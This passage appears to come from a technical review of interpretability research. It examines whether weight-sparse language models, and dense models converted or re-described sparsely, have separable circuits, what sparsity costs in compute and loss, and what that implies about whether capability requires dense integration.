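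Gao and colleagues' sixteenfold difference in circuit size has therefore not yet been confirmed as a measure of integration. They pruned the sparse and dense models by the same method, so its faults may inflate both results equally, or one more than the other. Drori proposes finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and then comparing the models again. The sparse models would keep their advantage if both sets of circuits grew by a similar factor, but if the sparse models' circuits grew much more, most of the apparent separation would have come from the pruning.

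## Dense models made sparse or re-described after training

All the sparse models described so far had sparsity built into their design or training. Most language models are trained without a sparsity constraint on their weights, so the small circuits in a weight-sparse model may have no counterpart in the models people use. Some researchers have therefore started from existing dense models.

These results bear on three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that further training can convert a dense model into a sparse one that performs about as well. The second is that researchers can describe a dense model's computation in terms of units with few connections. The third, and strongest, is that dense models already work sparsely, with each behaviour depending on only a few of their existing parts. Evidence for the first two claims doesn't establish the third, because a dense model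 can have a sparse version without working sparsely itself.

### Removing attention from a trained model

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, converted the attention heads of two existing models, GPT-2 and the much larger OLMo-7B, to sparse attention. They counted attention edges, meaning pairs of positions in one head where the later position reads from the earlier one (or from itself). In an ordinary head every edge is active, because the softmax gives each position at least a tiny share of attention. A penalty on attention would shrink many shares without making any zero.

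The researchers therefore added a gate to each edge. If $a_{ij}$ is the ordinary share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $v_j$ is the value at $j$, the head now copies

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = 1 \text{ with probability } \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j), \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, so a query-key score of 4 opens the gate 98% of the time, and a score of −4 opens it 2% of the time. A closed gate lets nothing through. Because the gates reuse the head's own queries and keys, the original weights work in the new design unchanged.

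Training then looks for the fewest edges that keep the loss under a ceiling $\tau$:

$$\min\ \sum_{\text{layers}} \mathbb{E}\,|A| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau.$$

The expected number of edges, $\mathbb{E}\,|A|$, is the sum of the gates' probabilities of being open. An adjustable multiplier sets how much the loss counts relative to the number of edges. The multiplier falls while the loss is under the ceiling, so training concentrates on closing gates, and rises when the loss goes over. Because of this adjustment, nobody has to choose the strength of the penalty in advance. An extra term keeps the predictions close to those of the original model.

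| Model | Original loss | Ceiling | Edges left | Tokens per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% | 64 |
| OLMo-7B (7 billion parameters) | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% | 512 |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their ceilings, so the abstract's claim that they retain the original loss is slightly too strong. An increase of 0.04 lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 4%. The original models also didn't get the extra training that the sparse versions received. If they had, their losses might have fallen a little.

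A 64-token text has 2,080 possible edges in each head, so keeping 0.22% of them leaves about five. Across GPT-2's 144 heads, that is about ten edges per token, so each token can still collect information from several places.

Many of the missing edges probably did very little. An ordinary head has to distribute all of its attention even when there is nothing useful to copy, and in GPT-2's later layers much of it goes to the first token. In the sparse version, attention to the first token drops to about zero from layer 5 onwards, because a gated head doesn't have to copy anything.

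Short texts also make sparse attention easier, and this experiment used only a quarter of the 2,048 tokens that OLMo-7B can normally read. In a preliminary test on longer texts, Draye and colleagues gave a sparse and a dense version of LLaMA 3.2 1B the same further training on texts of up to 8,192 tokens. The sparse version kept about 0.4% of its edges, and the two were about equally good at finding a planted item in a long text (0.919 and 0.918 on one test, 0.922 and 0.925 on the other). But finding one item needs only a few well-placed edges, so combining evidence from all over a document would be a harder test.

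The MLP layers stayed dense. Each remaining attention edge copies a whole vector, and thousands of neurons can then act on it together. The experiment shows that positions in a text don't need to interact densely, but it leaves open whether neurons need to.

### Smaller circuits but a different computation

To compare circuits, the researchers used pairs of prompts with different right answers. In one pair, the first prompt mentions demonstrations that lasted "from the year 1363 to 13", and the second replaces 1363 with 1301. They ranked heads, or single edges, by how much the answer changed when they swapped in an activation from the other prompt. They then added heads or edges to the circuit in rank order until it accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer.

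Across the main tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. The sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads to continue a repeated string of letters, while the original needed 61.

The drop in circuit edges is less impressive than it looks, because the conversion cut the whole model's edges by a larger factor than any circuit's, about 450 in GPT-2 and 230 in OLMo-7B. The drop in heads is better evidence that the computation became more concentrated, although some heads in the sparse GPT-2 are almost entirely inactive and so were unlikely to appear in any circuit.

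The sparse circuits also differ from the dense ones by more than the removal of unimportant edges. On two tasks, only 40–50% of the most important heads in the sparse GPT-2 were among the most important in the original. For single edges, the overlap between a sparse head and the strongest attention in its dense counterpart was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for heads paired at random. The dense model's attention to the first token may lower that figure, since those edges are strong but probably have no function. Even so, Draye and colleagues conclude that training reorganised the computation, and they say they never aimed to preserve the dense circuit.

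This is good evidence that a dense model can be converted into a sparse one, but weak evidence that the original model worked sparsely. A clear circuit in the sparse GPT-2 explains how that model works, but finding out how the original continues a string of letters would still require studying the original.

### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

Gao and colleagues tried to link a sparse model to a particular dense model so that explanations of the sparse model would also apply to the dense one. They trained a weight-sparse transformer alongside an existing dense transformer, with a "bridge" before every attention module and MLP. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates back. The decoder is a linear map, and the encoder is a linear map followed by a step that keeps only the largest entries.

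The sparse model is still trained to predict text, but three further loss terms train it to match the dense model's computation. The first penalises errors in translating activations between the two models, in either direction. For the second, the dense model runs up to some layer, the bridge translates its activations, and the sparse model runs the remaining layers. This term penalises any difference between the resulting predictions and the dense model's own. The third does the same but starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one. These mixed runs matter because a translation could be accurate on average and still lose a small detail that later layers need.

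A four-layer model has eight modules, and each could come from either model, which gives $2^8 = 256$ possible mixtures. Training covers only the mixtures that switch from one model to the other once.

Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by steering the dense model, which means changing its activations to change its output. They picked a channel in the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotation marks and took the difference between its activations in the two cases. They then translated that difference through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations while the model processed a double-quoted string. The model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply.

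The second test was less successful. Python code needs a colon after `while True` and a new line after `return True`. A channel in another sparse model, bridged to the same dense model, is strongly negative on lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which should end in a colon. Steering with this channel made the dense model more likely to put a colon after `return True`, but the probability rose less steeply than in the first test. Gao and colleagues say the result is consistent with partly editing the relevant information.

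The first test shows that the dense model has a direction in its activations for the type of quotation mark, and that its later layers use it. This doesn't show that the dense model has the same circuit, because it could compute the type using hundreds of interacting neurons and still store the answer along one direction. A stronger test would check that disturbing each step of the sparse circuit changes the next step in the dense model too. Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary, and it covers two hand-picked channels and one small dense model.

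### Small sets of neurons in an unmodified model

Evidence that dense models already work sparsely has to come from unaltered models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits among the roughly 459,000 ordinary MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. Their main task was subject–verb agreement. For example, after "The athlete that the managers", the model should prefer "like" to "likes".

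They ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the top ones on 40 others, holding the remaining neurons at their averages. If $m$ is the model's preference for the right form of the verb, their main score for a circuit $C$ is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the intact model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron at its average. Suppose the preference is 5 in the intact model, 0 with every neuron ablated and 4.5 with only the circuit working. The circuit then recovers 90%. (Like Korznikov and colleagues, they call this score faithfulness.) They also ablated the circuit alone, to check that the preference disappeared.

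A circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the choice of verb. A circuit of about 200 recovered nearly all of the preference, and removing it left almost none. These counts include a neuron once for each position in the sentence where it appears, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. Unlike the circuit for "mirror" in the story model, this one seems to have no substitutes elsewhere. Arora and colleagues also ranked neurons one at a time instead of searching for sets whose removal does little harm, which makes accidental circuits like those Drori found less likely.

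Earlier studies missed such small circuits partly because of the units they used. Many treated the entries of an MLP's output vector as its neurons, but these coordinates, like those of the residual stream, have no special status. Using the activations of the hidden neurons instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of ranking neurons then made them as small as circuits found with sparse autoencoders, which earlier researchers had thought necessary for small circuits. Much of the apparent density on this task therefore came from the choice of units.

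The result is still narrower than the paper's title suggests. The experiment ablated only MLP neurons, so all the attention heads kept working. The score also measures only the distinction between singular and plural, and the frozen neurons can still supply whatever the sentences have in common. Two hundred neurons are enough to carry that distinction, but not to produce grammatical English.

The connections between these neurons are also far from sparse. The 1,000 most important neurons have about 500,000 possible connections between them, and a circuit needed roughly 100,000 of these to recover more than 80% of the preference. Each connection is an estimate of one neuron's direct influence on another rather than a single weight, so the number isn't comparable with the nine edges of the circuit that closes strings. But it suggests that a small group of neurons can be easy to separate from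 the rest of the model even when the neurons within it interact heavily. In Simon's terms, such a system could be nearly decomposable into groups but not into individual neurons.

Arora and colleagues also traced how a chat-trained version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with a large influence on the answer and picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons that promote the names of capitals. Strengthening or weakening any group except the one for "state" changed the model's top answer in the expected way. When they suppressed the Texas group, for instance, the model named the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting one neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state.

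The descriptions also show that these neurons aren't monosemantic. One neuron in the group for Dallas responds mainly to Houston, and one in the group that promotes "Austin" responds to words ending in "un". A neuron can matter for one question and do other things elsewhere, as superposition would predict. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a narrow behaviour depends on only a few neurons, but not that each neuron has a single function.

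### Splitting units without changing their sum

In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the functions of polysemantic units without changing the model's output. Their method splits a unit into several subunits whose activations always add up to the original activation.

Suppose a unit adds up the activations of four earlier neurons with weights of $(2, 3, 1, 2)$. Pictures of dogs activate it through the first and fourth neurons, and pictures of violins through the second, third and fourth. The method takes the examples that activate the unit most and groups them by which neurons contributed. It then gives each weight to the subunit for the group it contributes to most, or splits the weight between subunits if no group clearly dominates. The dog subunit gets $(2, 0, 0, 1)$ and the violin subunit gets $(0, 3, 1, 1)$. If the first and fourth neurons each have an activation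 of 1 and the others 0, the subunits output 3 and 1, which add up to the original unit's output of 4.

Bağcı and colleagues mainly tested this on DINOv2, an image model. Accuracy stayed at 84.3%. A score for the similarity of the images that most activate a unit, as measured by the model, rose from 36 to 65 out of 100. Splitting the weights at random gave much worse results, so the gain doesn't come only from having more units. On a test of how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation over all images, the average correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.34, though one concept still leaves most of a subunit's activity unexplained.

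The results for two small language models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B, were mixed. The outputs again matched exactly, but in one layer of Gemma some sparse autoencoders scored better than the subunits on three of the four interpretability tests. On one of those three, the subunits scored better when the researchers counted only activations above a quarter of a unit's maximum, so the problem was the weak activations, much as it was in the SoLU models.

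The exact match guarantees that the new description is accurate, but not that the parts are real, because any list of weights can be split into parts that add up to the original. The evidence that the parts are real comes from the similarity scores and from steering. Bağcı and colleagues suppressed subunits linked to a chosen object, which removed the object from an image model's captions and disturbed the rest of the caption less than other methods did.

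In the language models, the units split into subunits were entries of the MLP's output vector, the same coordinates in which Arora and colleagues found large circuits. These entries would probably look polysemantic even if every middle neuron had a clear meaning. Sorting the middle neurons by what they respond to may recover some of that meaning. The rest of the model receives only the sum of the subunits, so it cannot use them separately.

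The description is not sparse either. Most subunits have nonzero activation on most inputs, and subunits of different units may duplicate one another. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge both points and note that removing duplicates would make the match inexact.

### Replacing weight matrices with sparse factors

*Sparse Weight Decomposition* makes the opposite trade and gives up exactness to get fewer connections. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a model's table of weights $W$ by the product of two tables that consist partly of zeros:

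$$W \approx AB.$$

Each column of $A$, together with the matching row of $B$, forms a new unit. The column determines which inputs the unit reads, and the row determines which outputs it writes to. The full output is the sum of what the units write, so researchers can ablate one unit without changing the others' contributions.

With a fixed number of nonzero entries, $AB$ can't reproduce $W$ perfectly, and the method determines where the errors fall. By default, it minimises the errors on activations that occur when the model reads real text. Another version uses no text and keeps $AB$ as close as possible to $W$. With a quarter as many nonzero entries as $W$, the version without text was closer to $W$ (a relative error of 0.37, compared with 0.42), but the default version predicted text better. Weights that matter little on real text can change a lot without much effect on what the model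 does.

When Yan and colleagues replaced a single table in GPT-2, or in models with up to 27 billion parameters, the loss rose only slightly. At equal loss, their circuits had fewer edges than circuits built from transcoders. They also tried exact factorisations without zeros, which needed more edges for the same effect, and they attribute the difference to sparsity. Part of the difference follows from how they count edges. In GPT-2's second MLP table, a unit without zeros has 3,840 edges. With about 770 units and half as many nonzero entries in the two factors together as in the table, as in one of their analyses, a unit has about 1,500 edges on average. A circuit with the same number of these units would then have fewer edges even if the units were no clearer.

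Replacing all 48 tables in GPT-2's attention modules and MLPs caused errors to accumulate, and the loss was 3.90. Retraining the nonzero entries brought it down to 3.44, close to the 3.45 reached by a model trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights. With retraining, though, the method is closer to converting GPT-2 into a sparse model than to re-describing it, because the retraining optimized for accurate text prediction rather than agreement with GPT-2, and the repaired model may compute some things differently.

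The result is also much less sparse than the models of Gao and colleagues. It has about 27 million nonzero weights in place of 85 million, or nearly one in three, whereas their sparsest models keep one in 1,000. Nobody has published a description of a whole language model that is both exact and very sparse.

Yan and colleagues found some signs that their units are meaningful. In a circuit for choosing a later year, they examined six of the highest-ranked units, and four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements in unrelated text. The units' contributions were nearly uncorrelated in the MLP's second table, but in the first, whose outputs pass through a nonlinear function, the effect of one unit often depended on the others. Yan and colleagues warn against treating every unit as independent or as having one meaning.

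## What the sparse models cost, and in what units

A sparse model can be smaller than a dense one by one measure and much larger by another. Suppose a sparse network has a billion weights, of which only 10 million are nonzero, and predicts text as well as a dense network with 20 million weights. The sparse network has half as many nonzero weights, but running it takes fifty times as much arithmetic unless the chip can skip zeros.

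The claim that sparsity reduces capability can mean several things. The sparse model may have a higher loss than a dense one with the same total number of weights, zeros included, or with the same number of nonzero weights. It may need more compute (arithmetic operations) to train or to run. Or it may be slower on existing chips, even if it needs fewer useful operations. The experiments described so far measure these disadvantages in different units.

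| Method | Gain | Cost | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding class-selective units (Leavitt and Morcos) | Units respond more to a single class | Accuracy drops from about 52% to about 25% at a strong setting | Whether a wider network recovers the accuracy |
| SoLU alone (Elhage and colleagues) | Neurons seemed much clearer | Performs like a standard model 30–50% smaller | Whether the gap closes at larger sizes |
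| SoLU with LayerNorm (Elhage and colleagues) | About 60% of neurons seem clear, compared with 35%, in all but the largest model | Matches standard models to within 5% in size; training under 1% slower | How much the model relies on hidden features |
| Eight active neurons per layer (Korznikov and colleagues) | Description score of 0.87, compared with 0.61 | Eight times the MLP width at equal loss | How much the loss varies between runs |
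| Mixture of experts (OLMoE) | One neuron often predicts a concept well | Scores below a dense model with about half its total parameters | A dense model with the same training recipe |
| Weight sparsity (Gao and colleagues) | Circuits with about one-sixteenth as many edges | 100–1,000 times the compute at equal capability | How much each cause contributes |
| Sparse attention (Draye and colleagues) | Circuits with 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges | Loss about 0.02 to 0.04 higher | The original models after the same extra training |

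These figures can't be ranked against each other, and even a single row can look different in another unit. The story model with eight active neurons has to compute every activation, but it could then skip the zeros in the second half of each MLP layer. The MLP would need about four times the dense model's arithmetic with skipping and eight times without. The figure for sparse attention differs in kind because the researchers chose the permitted rise in loss beforehand.

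### Why scattered weights are slow

Gao and colleagues estimate that their weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. They don't break this figure down by cause, but a rough calculation shows how it could arise. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. If the chip still multiplies by the zeros, about 999 of every 1,000 multiplications contribute nothing. A dense model with as many weights as the sparse model has nonzero ones would need one-thousandth of the arithmetic. If the dense model needed ten times that many weights to match the sparse model's capability, it would still need only one-hundredth of the arithmetic.

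Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that usually train and run language models, can't easily skip the zeros. Most of a GPU's capacity for arithmetic is in its matrix units, called Tensor Cores, which work on whole blocks of numbers. The chip copies neighbouring entries of a table from its main memory into a small, fast memory, multiplies them as a block, and writes the result back. A block can be as large as 128 by 256. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the positions are random, a block of that size contains about 33 nonzero weights. Almost no block is empty, so the chip can't save time by skipping empty ones.

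The GPU also has more flexible arithmetic units, the CUDA cores, which can handle nonzero weights individually. On the H100, a widely used chip, they perform about 60 trillion operations a second, compared with about 989 trillion for the matrix units. In the ideal case, skipping zeros would be faster once fewer than about 6% of the weights were nonzero. Gao and colleagues found it was faster below 1%. The time needed to fetch scattered numbers from memory may explain the difference.

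When one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, perfect use of the slower units would reduce a thousandfold handicap in running these models to about sixteenfold. Better software could remove much of the handicap, though probably not all of it. Newer GPUs also have a faster mode for tables in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This mode can at most double the speed of the matrix units, and Gao and colleagues usually gained less.

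They argue that even a chip designed for sparse models couldn't be as efficient as a chip designed for dense models. It would have to send each nonzero weight separately to the right arithmetic circuit, and the wiring would take up space that a dense chip can use for more arithmetic. They therefore think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to be as capable as the best dense ones.

### Dead neurons and the cost of training

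Training would still take a lot of computation even if the chip could skip every zero weight. For each table of weights, a training step involves three large multiplications. The first computes the layer's output, the second passes the error back to earlier layers, and the third computes how to adjust each weight. The first two use the weights, so they could skip the zeros. The third multiplies activations by errors and produces an adjustment for every weight, including those at zero. The method needs all of these adjustments because any weight at zero may become nonzero later.

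In a dense model, the three multiplications each take about the same arithmetic. Skipping zeros could therefore reduce the arithmetic of training only to about a third of what a dense model with the same total size needs. Gao and colleagues suggest spreading the choice of connections over many steps, so that the full calculation happens less often. They also tried to save memory by storing the optimiser's running averages for only the most important weights, but this made training noticeably worse.

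Some of the remaining inefficiency reflects the researchers' priorities. They developed faster code for several operations, including one that finds the largest entries in a table without sorting them all. But their training setup wasn't suited to this code, and they preferred to run experiments quickly rather than rebuild the setup. The factor of 100 to 1,000 therefore describes their system at the time and isn't the minimum inefficiency of weight sparsity.

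Dead neurons also waste compute, but they probably explain only a small part of such a large factor. Removing a neuron that never fires leaves the output unchanged, so an MLP in which half the neurons are dead does twice as much arithmetic as it needs to. Dead neurons alone would account for a factor of 100 only if 99% of the neurons were dead. They may also have little effect on loss. According to the width law that Korznikov and colleagues fitted, replacing every dead neuron in their widest and sparsest story model with a working one would lower the loss by about 1%.

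Gao and colleagues kept at least four nonzero weights in each neuron, which made neurons less likely to die but raised the loss. Starting with a dense network and removing connections gradually would take a lot of compute in a large model. Some faster schedules, which removed most of the connections in the first few steps, reached a similar final loss.

### Capability per nonzero weight

Other researchers make networks sparse only to save memory and computation, not to make them easier to understand. In 2019, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed one of the best-known ideas in this research, the lottery ticket hypothesis, which is that a large network contains a much smaller one that could learn the task about as well on its own from the same starting weights. They found the smaller network by repeatedly training, removing small weights and retraining. *The Journey Matters* (Jin, Humayun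 and colleagues, 2025) points out that this takes too much computation for today's language models, so later methods remove weights during a single training run.

Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, used such a method to measure how loss depends on sparsity. They trained 48 language models and 112 image models, varying the amount of data, the number of nonzero weights $N$ and the share of weights at zero $S$. If $D$ is the amount of data, the loss approximately followed

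$$L = \left(a_S(1-S)^{b_S} + c_S\right)\frac{1}{N^{b_N}} + \left(\frac{a_D}{D}\right)^{b_D} + c.$$

The other letters are constants fitted to the results. If $N$ stays fixed, raising $S$ means spreading the same number of connections over a larger network. This shrinks the first bracket, which lowers the loss, but the benefit levels off because the bracket never falls below $c_S$. The formula also predicted the loss of a much larger language model, which had 2.3 billion weights before the researchers set 75% of them to zero.

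A language model with half its weights at zero matched a dense model that had 1.59 times as many nonzero weights. The factor rose to 2.16 with 75% of the weights at zero and to 2.63 with 87.5%. The figures for image models were almost the same. These sparse models were therefore more capable per nonzero weight than dense ones.

The sparse models perform better than dense models with the same number of nonzero weights, but worse than dense models of the same total size, counting zeros. A model with a billion weights, 75% of them zero, has 250 million nonzero weights and performs like a dense model with 540 million. With 87.5% of its weights at zero, a billion-weight model performs like a dense one with about 330 million.

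Some of the benefit depends on being able to put connections anywhere, but GPUs process such irregular patterns slowly. When Frantar and colleagues allowed only one nonzero weight in every group of four neighbours, the factor at 75% sparsity fell from 2.16 to 1.62. Allowing two in every eight gave 1.81. At 50% sparsity, similar restrictions made little difference.

Whether sparse training is worthwhile also depends on how one counts compute. A half-sparse language model has to train for longer than usual before it beats a dense one with the same number of nonzero weights and the same training budget. The usual amount of training is the amount that gives a dense model the lowest loss for its compute. The sparse model needs less than three times that amount if one counts only arithmetic with nonzero weights, and about 70 times if one also counts arithmetic with the zeros.

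A comparison can also favour the sparse model by giving it more data. The chip company Cerebras reported a roughly fivefold gain in capability per nonzero weight, but its sparse model had more than five times as much training data as the dense one. Frantar and colleagues, who discuss this report, found a twofold to threefold gain in their own comparison at a similar level of sparsity.

Jin and colleagues offer a different explanation for the advantage per nonzero weight. Their models also start dense, and they found that the final loss depends on the average number of nonzero weights over training. Suppose a model has 100 million weights for the first quarter of training, drops steadily to 20 million over the next half, and stays there. Its average is 60 million, so by this rule it should reach about the same loss as a dense model with 60 million weights, even though it uses only 20 million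 to make its predictions.

They tested the rule on pairs of sparse and dense models with the same average, including some with more than a billion weights, and the final losses were similar. By their count, the two kinds of model take equal compute to train, and the sparse one takes less to run. But their code only masked the removed weights and still did the arithmetic, so achieving these savings would require software or hardware that skips it.

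A dense start isn't always necessary. In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) kept sparsity constant throughout training by periodically removing the smallest weights and adding the same number of new connections at random. With the number of nonzero weights fixed and each piece of text seen once, loss first fell slightly as sparsity rose, then levelled off or rose a little. They attribute this to there being too little text for the largest networks to use their extra capacity.

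Sparsity helped more when models had to read the same text several times. Wu and colleagues fitted a formula to 500 training runs. It predicts that the best dense model for 1.3 billion tokens of text has 2.6 billion weights, and that a model with about 60% of its weights at zero could match it with 0.68 billion nonzero weights, or 1.7 billion including zeros. If that is right, the sparse model is smaller by either count. But this prediction is not a direct comparison of two trained models, and it applies when text is scarce, where dense models gain less from seeing it again.

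### Hardware, optimisation and capacity

A sparse model may need more resources than a dense one because hardware runs it inefficiently, because training fails to find the best sparse network, or because a sparse network of that size can't represent what the dense one does. Only the third reason bears directly on whether capability needs dense integration.

The extra time that a GPU spends multiplying by zero comes purely from the hardware, since skipping those multiplications would leave every prediction unchanged. The wiring problem in specialised chips would likewise make sparse models slower but no less accurate. Much of the compute needed to run the Python models seems to go to multiplying by zero, since so few of their weights are nonzero.

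If a change in the training method lowers a sparse model's loss at the same size and sparsity, some of the original loss was due to optimisation. Dead neurons and poorly chosen learning rates are two possible causes. Frantar and colleagues found that sparse image models trained from scratch needed about 2.5 to 4.9 times as much data to reach a given loss as those that started from a well-trained dense model, not counting the data used to train the dense model. The sparse networks could evidently represent a solution that good, but training from scratch took longer to find it.

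The averaging rule that Jin and colleagues found supports the same conclusion. In the example above, the final network makes its predictions with 20 million connections, so it can't need the other 80 million to represent what it learned. Those 80 million may still have helped in finding the 20 million during training.

The limit on what a sparse network can represent is harder to isolate. Gao and colleagues warn in their survey, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, that strong sparsity can both complicate optimisation and reduce what a model can express. Both effects could contribute to SoLU's penalty of 30–50% and to the extra width of the story model. Frantar and colleagues sometimes saw slightly worse results when only one weight in 64 was nonzero, which they suspect was due to imperfect pruning and optimisation.

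A dense network can represent everything a sparse network of the same total size can, because it can set the same weights to zero, but the reverse isn't true. Somewhat worse performance from the sparse network is therefore unsurprising, and it shows only that the removed connections had some use. They might have added more separate parts or tied the existing parts together.

Comparing models with equal numbers of nonzero weights is more informative. Frantar and colleagues' models, like the Python models, improved when the same number of connections was spread over a larger network, at least up to 87.5% sparsity. This is evidence against a need for dense interaction. But at that level a neuron with 1,000 possible inputs still has 125, and the researchers didn't test whether their networks had separable parts. Their results show that a network can do without most of its possible connections,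 but not that its functions can be kept apart.

The penalty for sparsity may also be uneven across the network. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that Drori's story models, which combine a sparse core with a dense output table, recover more of the lost performance than fully sparse training does. Some of the penalty may therefore come from making the output table, which scores the possible next tokens, sparse rather than from sparsity in the layers that do most of the computation.

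## Whether a performance cost shows that integration is inherent

Conclusions about integration drawn from comparisons between sparse and dense networks depend on assumptions. We need them to infer that capability doesn't require integration from a sparse network performing as well as a dense one, and also to infer that it does from sparse networks always performing worse. These assumptions are easier to check when written out.

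The argument from success is:

1. Some sparse network performs as well as a dense one.
2. The parts of that sparse network have functions of their own.
3. If a network made of such parts has a capability, then the capability does not need integration.
4. So the capabilities that the two networks share do not need integration.

The argument from cost is:

1. Every sparse network so far performs worse than a comparable dense one.
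2. If a sparse network could perform as well, researchers would have found one by now.
3. Sparse networks perform worse because capability needs integration, and not for some other reason.
4. So capability needs integration.

It is easier to argue from success than from failure. The claim that capability needs integration covers all possible networks, so a single fully capable network with separate parts would refute it. Failed attempts to build one can't prove the claim, however many there are, because the next attempt might succeed.

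### When a sparse network matches a dense one

None of the experiments described so far provides a broadly capable network that matches a dense one and clearly consists of separate parts. Korznikov and colleagues' story model comes closest. It matches a dense model's loss and its neurons are much easier to describe, but it only predicts children's stories. Large mixture-of-experts models are far more capable, but each expert may be thoroughly integrated inside. Frantar and colleagues' sparse models outperform dense ones with the same number of nonzero weights, but nobody checked whether their parts have functions of their own.

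A sparse model can also match a dense model's loss but lack some of its abilities. If a model needs an ability for only one token in 1,000, and the sparse model's loss on those tokens is higher by 3, which makes the correct token about 20 times less likely, its average loss rises by only 0.003. The SoLU experiments counted gaps of up to 0.01 as a close match, and a slight improvement on common words could offset that increase completely. The SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at factual questions than standard models with nearly the same loss. Gao and colleagues found that mostly the same tokens are hard for sparse and dense models, but losing an ability needed this rarely would hardly affect that correlation.

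The choice of tasks is another weakness. The best evidence for separate parts comes from tasks like closing a string, which researchers chose because they are simple and have clear answers. If separable abilities are also the easiest to trace, researchers will keep finding separable circuits even if most of a model's abilities are integrated. The argument from success therefore has to be made separately for each ability. Showing that a network can match quotation marks without integration is little evidence of whether it can plan or carry out long chains of reasoning without it.

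A sparse network that matches a dense one's performance also doesn't show how the dense one works. Philosophers call a function multiply realizable if systems with different internal workings can perform it. For example, one program might multiply two numbers by looking up the answer in a stored table, and another by repeated addition. Finding the table in the first program wouldn't show that the second has one too. This doesn't threaten the argument from success, because its conclusion is about capability rather than any particular dense model. But the argument doesn't show that the dense models in use today have separable parts, which is a further conclusion many people want to draw.

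Gao and colleagues hope to bridge this gap. They think sparse and dense transformers of all sizes may plausibly learn the same basic circuit patterns. If so, researchers could study a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 to learn what to look for in larger dense ones. The sparse version of GPT-2 is a reason not to assume this, because it came to rely on many different attention heads even though its training started from the original's weights.

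The objection is weaker when Yan and colleagues replace a single table of a dense model's weights with sparse factors, because the rest of the model is unchanged. But they point out that a dense table can be factorised in many ways, much as 12 is both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6. Finding sparse factors doesn't show that the model's computation is organised around them.

### Sparse networks without separate parts

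The argument from success also needs evidence that the sparse network has separate parts, and a low number of connections isn't enough to show this. For example, a network of 16 units with three connections each has 16 × 3 / 2 = 24 connections in total, because every connection joins two units.

One way to place them is to sort the units into four groups of four and connect each unit to the other three in its group. Each group then has six connections, none run between groups, and the system is fully decomposable. Another way is to place the 24 connections at random, still with three for each unit. If we keep the same four groups, 12 of a unit's 15 possible partners are in other groups, so the expected number of connections between groups is

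$$24 \times \frac{12}{15} = 19.2.$$

The two networks are equally sparse, but one consists of four independent parts, while in the other, about 19 of the 24 connections run between the supposed parts.

This comparison is a little unfair, because we chose the random network's groups without looking at its connections. In most random networks of this kind, some loop of connections visits every unit exactly once. If we cut that loop into four groups of four units, each group contains at least three connections, so at most 12 run between groups. The best grouping may leave even fewer. Grouped this way, the same random network looks much more modular. Researchers who search a sparse network for parts should therefore compare what they find with the best grouping of a random network that has the same number of connections.

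The four main parts of the circuit that closes strings have 41 connections. The circuit uses nine of them, and the other 32 (78%) lead outside it. It means little that this share is similar to the share of connections between groups in the example's random network (80%). Four parts picked at random from a network with thousands of units would probably have no connections to a common circuit. But the pruning procedure selected these four because they work together, so it was bound to find some connections between them.

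Counting connections also ignores their strength, so it would be more informative to measure the signals that the circuit's other 32 connections carry on ordinary code.

### When sparse networks do worse

The argument that integration is inherent starts from the claim that sparse networks perform worse than comparable dense ones. Whether they do depends on what "comparable" means. The sparse models of Frantar and colleagues did worse than dense models of the same total size, but better than dense models with the same number of nonzero weights, which is the more informative comparison.

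It's also doubtful that researchers would have found a matching sparse network if one existed. Gao and colleagues say that their training leaves many neurons dead and probably doesn't explore the possible patterns of connections as efficiently as it could. Failing to find a matching network is weaker evidence that none exists if the search was likely to miss it. Suppose we start out thinking there's a 50% chance that none exists. If current methods would miss a matching network nine times out of ten, their failure raises that probability to only 53%. If they would miss it just one time in ten, the probability rises to 91%. Nobody knows the true miss rate, but it could well be high, because training methods for sparse networks have had far less development than those for dense ones.

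Even if no sparse network could match a dense one of the same size, the reason might be that separate parts need more space. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review, takes this view of superposition, suggesting that polysemantic models could be compressed versions of larger networks. If so, worse performance at a fixed size would show that integration saves space, but not that capability requires it.

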